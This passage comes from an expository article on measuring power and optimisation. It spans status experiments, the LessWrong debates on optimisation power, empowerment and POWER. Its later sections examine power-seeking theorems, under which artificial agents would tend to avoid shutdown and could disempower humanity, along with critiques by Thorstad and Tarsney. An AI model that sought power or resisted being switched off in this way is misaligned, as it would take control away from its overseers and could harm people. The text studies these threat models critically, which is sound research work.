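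Fast and colleagues suggest that low status makes people resentful and that power frees them to act on it. The evidence that power and status interact in this way is modest. The P-value for the interaction was 0.03, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 3% of the time if there were no interaction. The low-power students also had some power, since they could set demeaning tasks too. They may have held back because their partner could retaliate. That would explain why power mattered, but not why status mattered among the high-power students, whose partners couldn't retaliate.

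The students' ratings of their roles are more useful for judging whether power and status are the same thing. On a scale from 1 to 5, those in the high-power condition rated their power at 4.46 and those in the low-power condition at 2.22. The admired role scored 4.56 for status and the other role 1.60. Changing a student's power had no detectable effect on perceived status, and changing status had none on perceived power. People can therefore tell the two apart and have one without the other, although Cheng and colleagues note that power and status usually go together in real groups.

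Morendil and Sotala could accept all of this and reply that Fast and colleagues varied respect and control, whereas they use "status" to mean something else. An experiment can show that one measured quantity can change without the other, but it can't show which of them a word should refer to. For example, the force of gravity on an astronaut is different on the Moon, while her mass stays the same. This proves that the two quantities are different, but not which of them "weight" should mean in everyday speech.

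Three researchers from the first experiment and a new co-author extended the idea to conflict at work in a later paper. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), they concluded that managers should avoid creating jobs with little status but a lot of power over others, because such positions make people prone to bad behaviour whatever their personalities.

Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen reported in 2012 that status tended to make people in their studies treat others more fairly, while power tended to make them treat others less fairly. Because their effects were opposite, status (respect) and power (control) cannot be the same quantity.

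### Success given at random

Unlike these experiments, a 2014 study by Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested whether people who succeed once find it easier to succeed again, as MacDonald did when his trades made him famous. The researchers chose recipients at random on four websites. They donated to projects on Kickstarter, endorsed product reviews on Epinions, gave awards to Wikipedia editors and added signatures to petitions on Change.org. On each site, the recipients went on to do better than similar people who had received nothing. Giving them more at the start made little further difference.

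Because chance decided who received the first success, the later difference between the groups can't have come from ability. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring ability from a run of good results. But the results don't confirm the theory of power conversion, because the later successes were mostly of the same kind as the first, with donations leading to more donations and awards to more awards. To test conversion, researchers could give awards to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors and then see whether people were more willing to fund their Kickstarter projects.

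## Attempts to repair the measure, from 2012

From 2012, a few contributors to LessWrong tried to fix the 2008 formula. The formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. It also needs a baseline, and nobody has found a general method for choosing one.

### How much better?

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that a score in bits measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits more improbable than the best human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong thought such an AI was nothing to fear.

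One reader answered that this was a strength of the measure, because it would show that the world didn't allow much improvement in that direction. Another gave the example of a problem in which half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the greatest possible value, so one bit gets nearly all of that value and a further 100 bits add almost nothing. Both replies are fair, but they imply that we need a second number to measure how much value the bits added.

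Armstrong had been studying ways to check that an AI changes the world as little as possible, and he suggested using them in reverse, to measure how far an agent moves the world from the status quo. An AI that surrounds a star with solar collectors to make sure of one coin toss scores only about 1 bit on the original measure, but it would score highly on this one. However, an asteroid strike would also score highly, and a museum guard who keeps everything where it was would score nothing.

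He soon returned to the problem and considered gambles. Average scores can mislead here, as they did with the coin toss between Ana's best and worst flats. An even chance of her favourite or her fourth favourite averages 2 bits, the same as getting her second favourite for certain. But the gamble is far better than the certain flat if she values only her favourite highly, and far worse if she values her second favourite almost as much as her favourite.

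Armstrong considered counting each gamble as a separate outcome. Ana could then face infinitely many outcomes, and only one, getting her favourite flat for certain, would be the best. That outcome would score infinitely many bits. If we averaged scores as before, even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of the best flat, with the worst flat otherwise, would get an infinite score.

Alex Altair also tried to bring in utilities, eleven years before his draft that used only an ordering. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) compares two agents that got equally good outcomes and had the same chance of doing at least that well. The second agent's result seems less impressive if it missed much better outcomes, and more impressive if it avoided much worse ones. The 2008 formula gives both agents the same score in either case.

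Altair therefore looked at how an agent changes expected utility. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises, and he wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, because optimisers can use what they gain to gain more. He tentatively proposed

OP = (rate of change of expected utility) / | expected utility |.

If Ana's expected utility is 50 and rises by 5 a year, her optimisation power is 10% a year. But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to all her utilities would lower her optimisation power to 5% a year, and subtracting 50 would make it undefined, because we would be dividing by zero.

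Altair knew about this problem and suggested that there might be a natural zero. An agent with no resources can't do anything, so perhaps having nothing is worth 0. This is hard to accept if an agent cares about something besides its own resources. For example, a mother might prefer having nothing and a healthy child to being rich with a sick one. *What is optimization power, formally?* called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

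Any measure that uses utilities has to give the same score when we multiply all the utilities by the same positive number or add the same number to each. Only comparisons between gaps in utility mean anything, for example that the gap between Ana's first and second flats is a tenth of the gap between her first and last.

AlexMennen, commenting on Altair's post, suggested a unit that passes this test: the standard deviation of the utilities of the agent's options, which measures how widely they are spread. Suppose three equally likely flats are worth 0, 9 and 10 to Ana. Their average is 6.33 and their standard deviation is 4.50, so getting the second-best flat scores (9 − 6.33)/4.50 = 0.59. If that flat were worth only 1, the average would be 3.67 and it would score −0.59. The score therefore distinguishes a second choice that is nearly as good as the first from one that is barely better than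 the last.

However, these scores don't add up as bits do. Suppose the owner of the machine with ten switches wants as many right as possible. Random settings get 5 right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58, so getting all ten right scores 5/1.58 = 3.16. If the scores added up, it would score 10, because getting one switch right scores 1 when that switch is scored on its own.

### A share of the utility

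*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) starts from the same intuition about second choices and tries to keep the bits. The 2008 formula uses the share of baseline *probability* that belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The post replaces this with their share of baseline *utility*, counted upwards from the worst outcome *w*:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ [ Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over every *y* at least as good as *x* / Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over every *y* ].

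Counting from the worst outcome removes the effect of adding a constant to the utilities, and taking a share removes the effect of multiplying them.

For the flats worth 0, 9 and 10, the best flat has a share of 10/19 and scores 0.93 bits. The second-best has a share of (9 + 10)/19, which is 1, so it scores 0 bits. It would still score 0 if it were worth 1 or 9.99, because the worst flat never adds anything to the total. The formula thus fails in the case that inspired it. If the second-best flat is worth 1, the best flat's score also falls to 0.14 bits, although getting the best is then a much greater success.

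*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports a different flaw. According to the post, we can make any score as low as we like by adding an extremely bad outcome that has no chance of happening, because nearly all the baseline utility then comes from avoiding that outcome.

The calculation doesn't support this. Suppose we add to Ana's list a flat on the seabed, which the office will never offer.

| Worst outcome on the list | Bits for the second-best flat | Bits for the best flat |
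|---|---|---|
| The real third flat, worth 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| A seabed flat worth −90 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| A seabed flat worth −990 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2008 formula, which ignores utilities | 0.58 | 1.58 |

The scores rise and approach those of the 2008 formula. Measured from −990, the three real flats are worth 990, 999 and 1,000, so each flat's share is almost exactly its probability. An impossible outcome can therefore distort the score by removing the information about utilities that the formula was supposed to add, which is a serious defect.

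### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, had already connected utilities with bits in another way. Anyone who designs an efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes they expect and long ones to outcomes they don't. An outcome with probability *q* gets about log₂(1/*q*) bits. Wentworth's idea was to choose the probabilities so that *desirable* outcomes get the short descriptions. In base 2, the rule is

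*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / Σ 2^*u*(*y*), summed over every outcome *y*.

An outcome's description then becomes one bit shorter for every extra unit of utility. If three flats have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the rule gives them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and their descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in this code.

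Wentworth also split the average length of a description into two parts:

average length = H(*p*ₐ) + D(*p*ₐ ‖ *q*).

Here *p*ₐ gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent takes action *a*, and H is their entropy. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits used by a code designed for the wrong probabilities. An agent can therefore raise expected utility by making the world more predictable, making it more like the model *q*, or both.

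In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this could work for somebody whose utility has no upper limit, such as a person who always wants more paperclips, since no description can be shorter than 0 bits. Wentworth answered that every outcome would then need an infinitely long description, but we could still say that one outcome needs two bits more than another. Only such differences matter when we compare actions.

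The translation is mathematically exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why it doesn't give us a unit for optimisation power. If we write the same preferences as 0, 10 and 20, moving from the worst flat to the middle one saves 10 bits instead of 1. These "bits" are units of utility, so their size is still arbitrary.

A commenter suggested that real agents might set the scale themselves, because they don't always choose the best option. If Ana follows Wentworth's rule and picks one flat over another four times out of five, the flats' utilities differ by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Someone replied by asking where the scale would come from in general. In Ana's case it comes from how consistently she chooses, so a more careful person with the same preferences would appear to have larger utilities.

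### Six conditions and what they rule out

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists the properties a good measure of optimisation should have, as Shannon did for information. It compares a baseline distribution *p* with the distribution *p*ₐ that results from an action.

| Condition | What it requires | Earlier measures that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | 2008 formula, utility shares |
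| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | None |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing | Altair's ratio |
| Zero for no gain | An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores 0 | 2008 formula, utility shares |
| Strict monotonicity | More expected utility always means a higher score | 2008 formula, utility shares |
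| Convex-linearity | Tossing a coin between two actions scores the average of their scores | None |

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It shouldn't depend on things like the seabed flat, and it should provide information that expected utility doesn't.

The main result is that any measure meeting the six formal conditions must be almost the same as expected utility. Convex-linearity requires the score of an action to be the average of some score *v* given to each outcome. Strict monotonicity then requires *v* to rank every possible gamble in the same order as the agent's utility function *u*. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so *v* is *u* on a new scale. The condition about no gain sets the zero point at the expected utility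 of the baseline.

The only choice left is the unit, which could be, for example, AlexMennen's standard deviation or the gap in utility between two chosen outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* treats the result as moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that no measure can meet all seven conditions, because a unit that depends subtly on the baseline might still be interesting.

A reader questioned the conditions. Suppose somebody who wants money could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under strict monotonicity, taking the job must score higher, although the robbery seems harder to pull off. The reply under *Optimisation Measures* was that we might want to credit only useful optimisation, which is Armstrong's distinction again. Requiring the score to follow expected utility means choosing to measure how good a result is, which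 leads back to utility.

### Garrabrant's proposal

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts with a notion of *disturbance*, which is how far an action moves the probabilities from the baseline, whether for better or worse. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility:

OP = minimum of D(*p* ‖ *p*′), over every distribution *p*′ with at least as much expected utility as *p*ₐ.

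An agent gets no credit for rearranging things it doesn't care about, because a smaller disturbance would have done as well. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a magnitude equal to the smallest disturbance needed to undo the loss.

The AI that doesn't want a coin to land heads is a good test because there are only two outcomes, which keeps the calculation short. The last column shows the result of swapping the two distributions to get D(*p*′ ‖ *p*), a variation on Garrabrant's proposal.

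| Probability of avoiding heads | Average score, 2008 formula | Garrabrant's measure | Distributions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the baseline) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.999999 | 1.00 | 8.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

On Garrabrant's measure, the AI scores nothing for leaving the coin alone and a great deal for extra reliability. Going from 99% to 99.9999% adds 6.6 bits, compared with 0.01 on the 2008 formula. However, certainty of the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, even in Ana's draw for eight flats. One defence is that nobody is ever completely certain of anything. Swapping the distributions avoids the infinite score and gives Ana's favourite flat 3 bits again, but the AI then gets almost no credit for its last precautions.

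*Optimisation Measures* also gives reasons why the whole search might be a mistake. Utility functions may already be the right concept, or the right one may not involve utilities. It may also be better to start from a practical use for the measure than to copy Shannon's method. The post leaves open how scores should combine over a series of actions, which was a problem for AlexMennen's standard deviations.

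### Keeping the ranking

Altair came to think that optimisation doesn't involve utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that only agents need them, because agents have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection produces random mutations, some of which die out, and it never has to weigh a 70% chance of one thing against a 60% chance of another.

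*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) challenges this. Suppose one housing adviser gets Ana her first or third choice with equal probability, while another gets her second choice 90% of the time and her fourth 10% of the time. We can't tell from her ranking which adviser is the better optimiser. A similar problem arises if two advisers move her through a series of flats over ten years. We have to decide which year to judge them by, because we can't average positions in a ranking without assigning them numbers.

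If we use bits as the numbers, the first adviser averages 2.21 bits in the draw for eight flats and the second averages 1.90. This treats Ana's top four flats as if they were worth 3, 2, 1.42 and 1 to her. Those values come from the lottery, so averaging them gives her a utility function she may not have. Altair's position is safest when we are describing what one system did, and weakest when we want to compare systems whose results depend on chance.

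### Tacos and tidy rooms

The other weakness of the 2008 formula is its baseline. In his 2012 post, Altair admitted he couldn't work out how to describe the world "in the absence of" an optimiser. We might imagine that the optimiser's matter has vanished, that the optimiser is there but does nothing, or that it never existed. Each gives a different baseline, and it is hard to say what any of them would mean for evolution or a forest fire.

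Armstrong had noticed a related puzzle. The eight outcomes that were equally likely without a certain machine belong to worlds that don't contain it, but the world we want to score does. We therefore have to match each world without the machine to one that is the same "apart from" the machine, even when the matching world has a bad result that the machine would have prevented.

One of Altair's readers suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a cable, the baseline would treat every possible signal along the cable as equally likely. A paralysed person would then not score lower for being unable to raise an arm, since no signal from the brain could raise it. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls swerves into things, while a car with no driver stays still. Measured against the random baseline, someone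 who leaves the car parked would get a good score for avoiding a crash.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that much depends on circumstances, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we only count outcomes, having a taco scores the same in both places, because it is one outcome in each. We can fix this by using realistic probabilities. If a person who makes no special effort has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up with a taco in Berkeley and a 1 in a million chance in the desert, getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But we have to know how hard tacos are to get before we can assign those probabilities, and the commenter thought that working this out was "the entire problem".

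Another reader, Garrett Baker, worried that the measure depends on the observer's ignorance. Someone who fully understands an optimiser knows where it will steer things and isn't surprised when it does. An optimisation algorithm would therefore seem not to be an optimiser if its programmer knows what it will do.

Altair replied that the relevant surprise is the surprise we *would* feel if we believed there was no optimiser. Knowing about the optimiser removes our actual surprise but doesn't change this hypothetical one. When Baker persisted, Altair compared the score to length. Objects have lengths, but "a thing that has length" isn't the definition of an object. Similarly, the bits measure the amount of optimisation without defining it.

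A second reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose we think the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. Learning more about the robot doesn't change this score, but becoming surer that the room would have stayed untidy raises it. The reply added that we can test what happens without the robot instead of imagining it, by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

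This answers Baker's objection about the optimiser but not a similar one about the room. An observer who knew everything about the room would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to its being tidy without the robot, so the robot would score infinitely many bits or none. A single pair of experiments has the same problem. To get a figure like 11 bits, we would have to run the room without the robot thousands of times with small differences, and decide which differences to include.

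Another contributor hoped to stop the measure depending on an observer by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whoever observes it. On this proposal, a process optimises a system if it shortens the system's description. But this ignores what anybody wants. Ana prefers a furnished flat to an empty one, even though the empty one is simpler to describe.

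### Forgetting the driver

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, made a deeper criticism of the baseline in his essay *Meaning and Agency*. A reader quoted the passage under *Optimisation Measures*. Demski used Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive.

We might score the friend's driving against a baseline in which the car turns at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route leads to the airport, arriving scores nearly 16 bits. But Demski pointed out that this baseline doesn't match what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky is unsure about every turn but sure that they will reach the airport, because he believes his friend knows the way. If we used his beliefs as the baseline, arriving would score about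 0 bits.

To construct the random baseline, we have to ignore the fact that the driver is an agent but keep everything else we know about the city and the car. This is easy when we already know who the driver is. Demski doubted that there was a clear way to do this in general, and suspected that any exact procedure would have to include a way of detecting agents. He concluded that the measure is useful for checking that something we have already identified is an agent, but not for finding agents.

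### The bottle cap

We might avoid the baseline's problems by defining an optimiser without one. The AI researcher Daniel Filan began by attacking a common definition, under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were scrambled at random. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives his counterexample and credits Demski with at least half of the idea. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle much better than no cap or a mangled one would, yet it isn't optimising anything.

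The 2008 formula has the same difficulty. If only one in sixteen open bottles would get through a journey in a bag without spilling, a cap that prevents spills scores 4 bits. The cap's designer was an optimiser, but the cap itself doesn't search for ways to stop a leak.

Filan later raised the opposite objection in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, arguing that the definition misses some optimisers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described people who seem responsible for what they do even though they couldn't have done otherwise, because somebody was standing by to make them do it. Filan realised that in similar cases an optimiser can make no difference to the result. Suppose Ana spends a month persuading the office to give her the garden flat. Unknown to her, her cousin had already decided to arrange it if she failed. Ana clearly steered the outcome,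 but she would have got the flat anyway, so her work scores 0 bits on this baseline, and by Barry's definitions she was merely lucky.

Filan himself thinks agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. We find out whether something is an optimiser by examining its insides, perhaps checking whether it compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves some goal. He worried that AI researchers might train a program to get good results without realising that it had started doing its own optimisation inside. This approach handles both of his cases, since Ana considers her options and the cap doesn't. It is less suitable for natural selection, which has no such inner workings.

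### Systems that recover

In his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint proposed a definition of an *optimising system* that requires neither a baseline nor knowledge of the system's internals. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer calculating the square root of 2. A simple method is to take any guess *x* and replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. If somebody changes 1.4167 to 10, the next guesses are 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.4145 and 1.4142. The calculation recovers from any change that leaves the guess positive, so the positive numbers are its basin. If somebody changes the guess to −10, the guesses approach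 −1.4142 instead.

The definition doesn't require us to ask what number the computer would have contained without the program. It also excludes the bottle cap, because the cap does nothing to bring the water back if we pour out half of it. One commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, which people could not expect to remove. The commenter thought an ordinary cap differs from a genuine optimiser because it stays on in a much narrower range of conditions.

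The definition also partly handles Ana's case. She ends up in the garden flat whether she succeeds or fails at the office, so she and her cousin together form an optimising system. But the definition applies to the whole system and doesn't measure how much of the work was hers. To divide the credit, we would probably have to ask what would have happened without her, so we would need the baseline again.

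Another objection is that the definition includes too much. A wet cup dries out from almost any starting point, and a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley even if we push it a little way back up, so both count as optimisers. Altair accepts this for his own similar definition, and regards agents as a special kind of optimiser that needs separate study. A definition that picks out only people and dangerous machines would need further conditions.

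We also have to choose which disturbances to consider. A power cut would stop the calculation of the square root, and Ana's death would end her search for a flat. We call both of them robust because we have ordinary mishaps in mind. To say how small the target is compared with the basin, we also need a way to measure the size of each. If the target is 1/1,024 of the basin, we could call that 10 bits, but that uses the 2008 formula with a baseline in which every state in the basin is equally likely.

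In October 2025, Dovetail's *Optimization* page still described researchers as disagreeing about what optimisation is, both formally and intuitively. The page listed several kinds of strength instead of choosing one measure, including how far a system moves up an ordering, how many bits that movement amounts to, how fast it happens, how robust the system is and how *retargetable* it is, meaning how easily it could pursue a different goal. A ball in a valley may be very robust, but it can't be retargeted without reshaping the ground, while Ana can decide tomorrow that she prefers the attic and start working towards that.

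## Formal measures of power over many possible goals, to 2026

Ana's freedom to change her mind about the attic is worth little if she can't get it. Some researchers have tried to measure this sort of ability directly, by working out what an agent could achieve in its situation instead of scoring what it did. Like Morriss, they treat power as an ability.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence its own future. They treated the world as a communication channel of the kind Shannon studied. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it later through its senses. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information it can carry:

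empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the agent's action or series of actions, and *S*′ is what it senses afterwards. I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces our uncertainty about *S*′. We use the probability distribution over actions, *p*(*a*), that makes I largest.

Suppose Ana's cousin will give her whichever of the eight flats she names. If she names one at random, learning her choice removes all 3 bits of our uncertainty about where she will live, so her *empowerment* is 3 bits. In a fair draw it is 0, because nothing she does affects the result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". Partial control gives a value in between. If only two flats are left and her cousin mishears one request in ten, her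 empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if her cousin always heard correctly.

The random choices are only a way of measuring the channel, and Ana doesn't have to act that way herself. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that even an agent trying to increase its empowerment would act differently.

An agent's measured empowerment depends on what we count as its future. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that influence the agent cannot observe does not add to its empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" picks out the parts of the future that the agent wants to control.

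Empowerment also depends on whether we take circumstances into account. Suppose there are two buttons, one for the garden flat and one for the attic, and they swap functions every day. Averaged over many days, each button gives each flat half the time, so empowerment is 0. If we calculate it separately for each day, it is 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls the first version context-free and the second context-dependent.

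*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from *subjective* empowerment, the control it believes it has. If Ana doesn't know that her cousin runs the draw, her objective empowerment is 3 bits and her subjective empowerment is 0.

### POWER

Empowerment does not measure whether an agent's influence would help it achieve anything. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and called their measure of it POWER.

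In their model, a goal is a *reward function* R, which gives a number to every state the agent could be in. The agent collects a reward at each step, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. V\*(*s*) is the largest total the agent could collect starting from state *s*. POWER averages this over a distribution of possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(*s*) − R(*s*) ].

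Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

The simplest case is an agent that moves straight to an end state and stays there. Its POWER is then the average value of the best end state it can reach. Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With one reachable end state, the average is 1/2. With *n* of them, the best is worth less than *x* only if all *n* are, which has probability *x*ⁿ, so the average value of the best is

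∫ (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* from 0 to 1 = *n*/(*n* + 1).

POWER is 2/3 with two end states, 4/5 with four and 8/9 with eight. Each doubling adds one bit of empowerment but less POWER than the doubling before, because the best of four end states is usually good already.

The formula also covers options that an agent can only partly use. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in one state for ever but can visit another only on alternate steps. As γ approaches 1, its POWER approaches 7/12, which is between the 1/2 it would have with only one state to stay in and the 2/3 it would have with two.

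Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending only on where the agent is after a fixed number of steps. Suppose Ana can spend July by the sea or in the hills, and August in Paris or Rome. In the first case she can combine these freely, while in the second the sea leads to Paris and the hills to Rome. She has more control in the first case, but her empowerment over each month alone is 1 bit in both. If the two months count equally and the rewards are uniform as before, her POWER is 0.67 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Her empowerment over the whole summer also differs, at 2 bits and 1 bit.

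### Four storerooms

A small example shows how these abilities differ from the score given by the 2008 formula. Ana's building has four storerooms, and by default each tenant is equally likely to get any of them. Ana may choose any storeroom, but in her hurry she takes the one she likes least. Her neighbour Omar has no choice and is randomly assigned his favourite.

| | Empowerment | POWER | Score for the result |
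|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who can choose and takes the worst | 2 bits | 4/5 | 0 bits |
| Omar, who cannot choose and gets the best | 0 bits | 1/2 | 2 bits |

An observer who inferred power from these scores would get the order wrong. Omar has nonzero POWER because he can expect a storeroom of average value without doing anything. POWER, unlike empowerment, therefore includes some of what Barry called luck.

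### Whose goals?

POWER depends on which goals we average over. If we consider only agents that want to be switched off, the state of being switched off has the greatest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, so they compare each distribution of goals with its rearrangements.

Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to two rooms, and an agent values the three rooms at 3, 2 and 1. The best room is behind the second door in four of the six ways to assign these values. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, then for any distribution of goals, at least as many rearrangements of that distribution give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

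Counting rearrangements is a good answer to someone who picks an odd set of goals to make a position look powerful. But we can use the count to infer how likely a goal is only if all rearrangements are equally likely. Turner and colleagues accept that some may be more likely than others, and that people who design artificial agents try to give them good goals.

The path with more POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. In one example, going north gives a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives 2/3, yet north-east is better for two-thirds of goals, because going north to keep an extra option open would be a detour for most agents.

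Another problem is that V\* assumes the agent always makes the best possible choices. Anyone can buy the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues agree that it would be wrong to say a reader has the power to win. They suggest replacing the best possible behaviour with the best the agent knows about. In their example, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 if rewards are uniform. This rises to 3/4 once the agent learns how to reach three end states, and to 5/6 once it learns how to reach two more, each reachable by only one of an enormous number of actions. Under this definition, learning can make an agent more powerful even if nothing else changes.

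### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues developed POWER to examine the claim that artificial agents with very different goals would nearly all seek power, because power helps with most goals. Some researchers fear that such agents would permanently disempower humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raised five objections to using theorems like those of Turner and colleagues to support this fear. He developed some of these objections further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

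Thorstad points out that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without going to extremes. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that agents will overpower humanity has to show that they would want power enough to accept that result. He thinks the theorems mostly show that agents will tend to keep their options open and avoid being switched off. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

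Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose we replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most agents should want to go there. If that is right, we have an easy way to make artificial agents safe. But if the reasoning fails because a sensible agent would see that the sheep are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

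The problem is that Dreamland's POWER depends on how agents value its states. If it has 100 states with independent rewards, its POWER is 100/101. If every agent values all 100 equally, it is 1/2, the same as for a single "off" state. So the definition can handle Dreamland only if we already know which differences agents care about. The scores in bits had the same weakness, since they depended on how somebody divided the world into outcomes.

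Thorstad's remaining objection in the 2026 paper is that rearranged values tell us little about a particular agent. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. We can write down the opposite values, but he was never likely to have them. Listing more crimes would increase the number of bad rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They did conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish this. His objections do little to weaken POWER as a measure of ability, because an agent can be able to do something without being inclined to do it.

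### Tarsney's rankings

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes fewer assumptions about goals and situations. He describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and he considers four ways to make this precise.

He then asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. We know only that no outcome is favoured beforehand, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

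| Position A is more powerful than B if | Given the choice, a random agent is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | More likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others, after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose A |

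The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had warned that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, the claim that power is useful becomes uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his simpler results are elementary but replies that they have consequences. An agent that prefers a more powerful position may also take some risk to reach it. The results also help explain why survival, information and money are useful for so many purposes, since each tends to widen the range of lotteries available.

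These rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of every kind of random agent. His proof compares two kinds of influence, which Ana's eight flats can illustrate. A *veto* lets her remove one flat from the draw, leaving an equal chance of each of the other seven. *Extra tickets* let her raise her chance of one flat to 3/10, leaving a 1/10 chance of each of the others.

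If Ana dreads one flat and would be equally happy in any other, the veto is better, because it guarantees her a flat she likes, while the tickets give her only a 9/10 chance of one. If she wants one flat and would be equally unhappy in any other, the tickets are better, because they give her a 3/10 chance of getting it, while the veto gives her a 1/7 chance. Whether the veto or the tickets give her more power depends on how many flats she would be content with.

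The two earlier measures do give complete rankings, but they disagree here.

| | Empowerment | POWER, with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.19 bits | 0.56 |
| Extra tickets | 0.15 bits | 0.58 |

Both figures are correct. The veto gives Ana slightly more empowerment, which measures how much her choice changes the probabilities. It gives her less POWER, which measures how much she can expect to gain, because with uniform rewards she gains more by making her favourite flat more likely than by avoiding the worst.

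Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position could give it better prospects than absolute power. In a world more like ours, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous or means giving up a quiet life, he thinks we may be able to predict much less.

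### Other people

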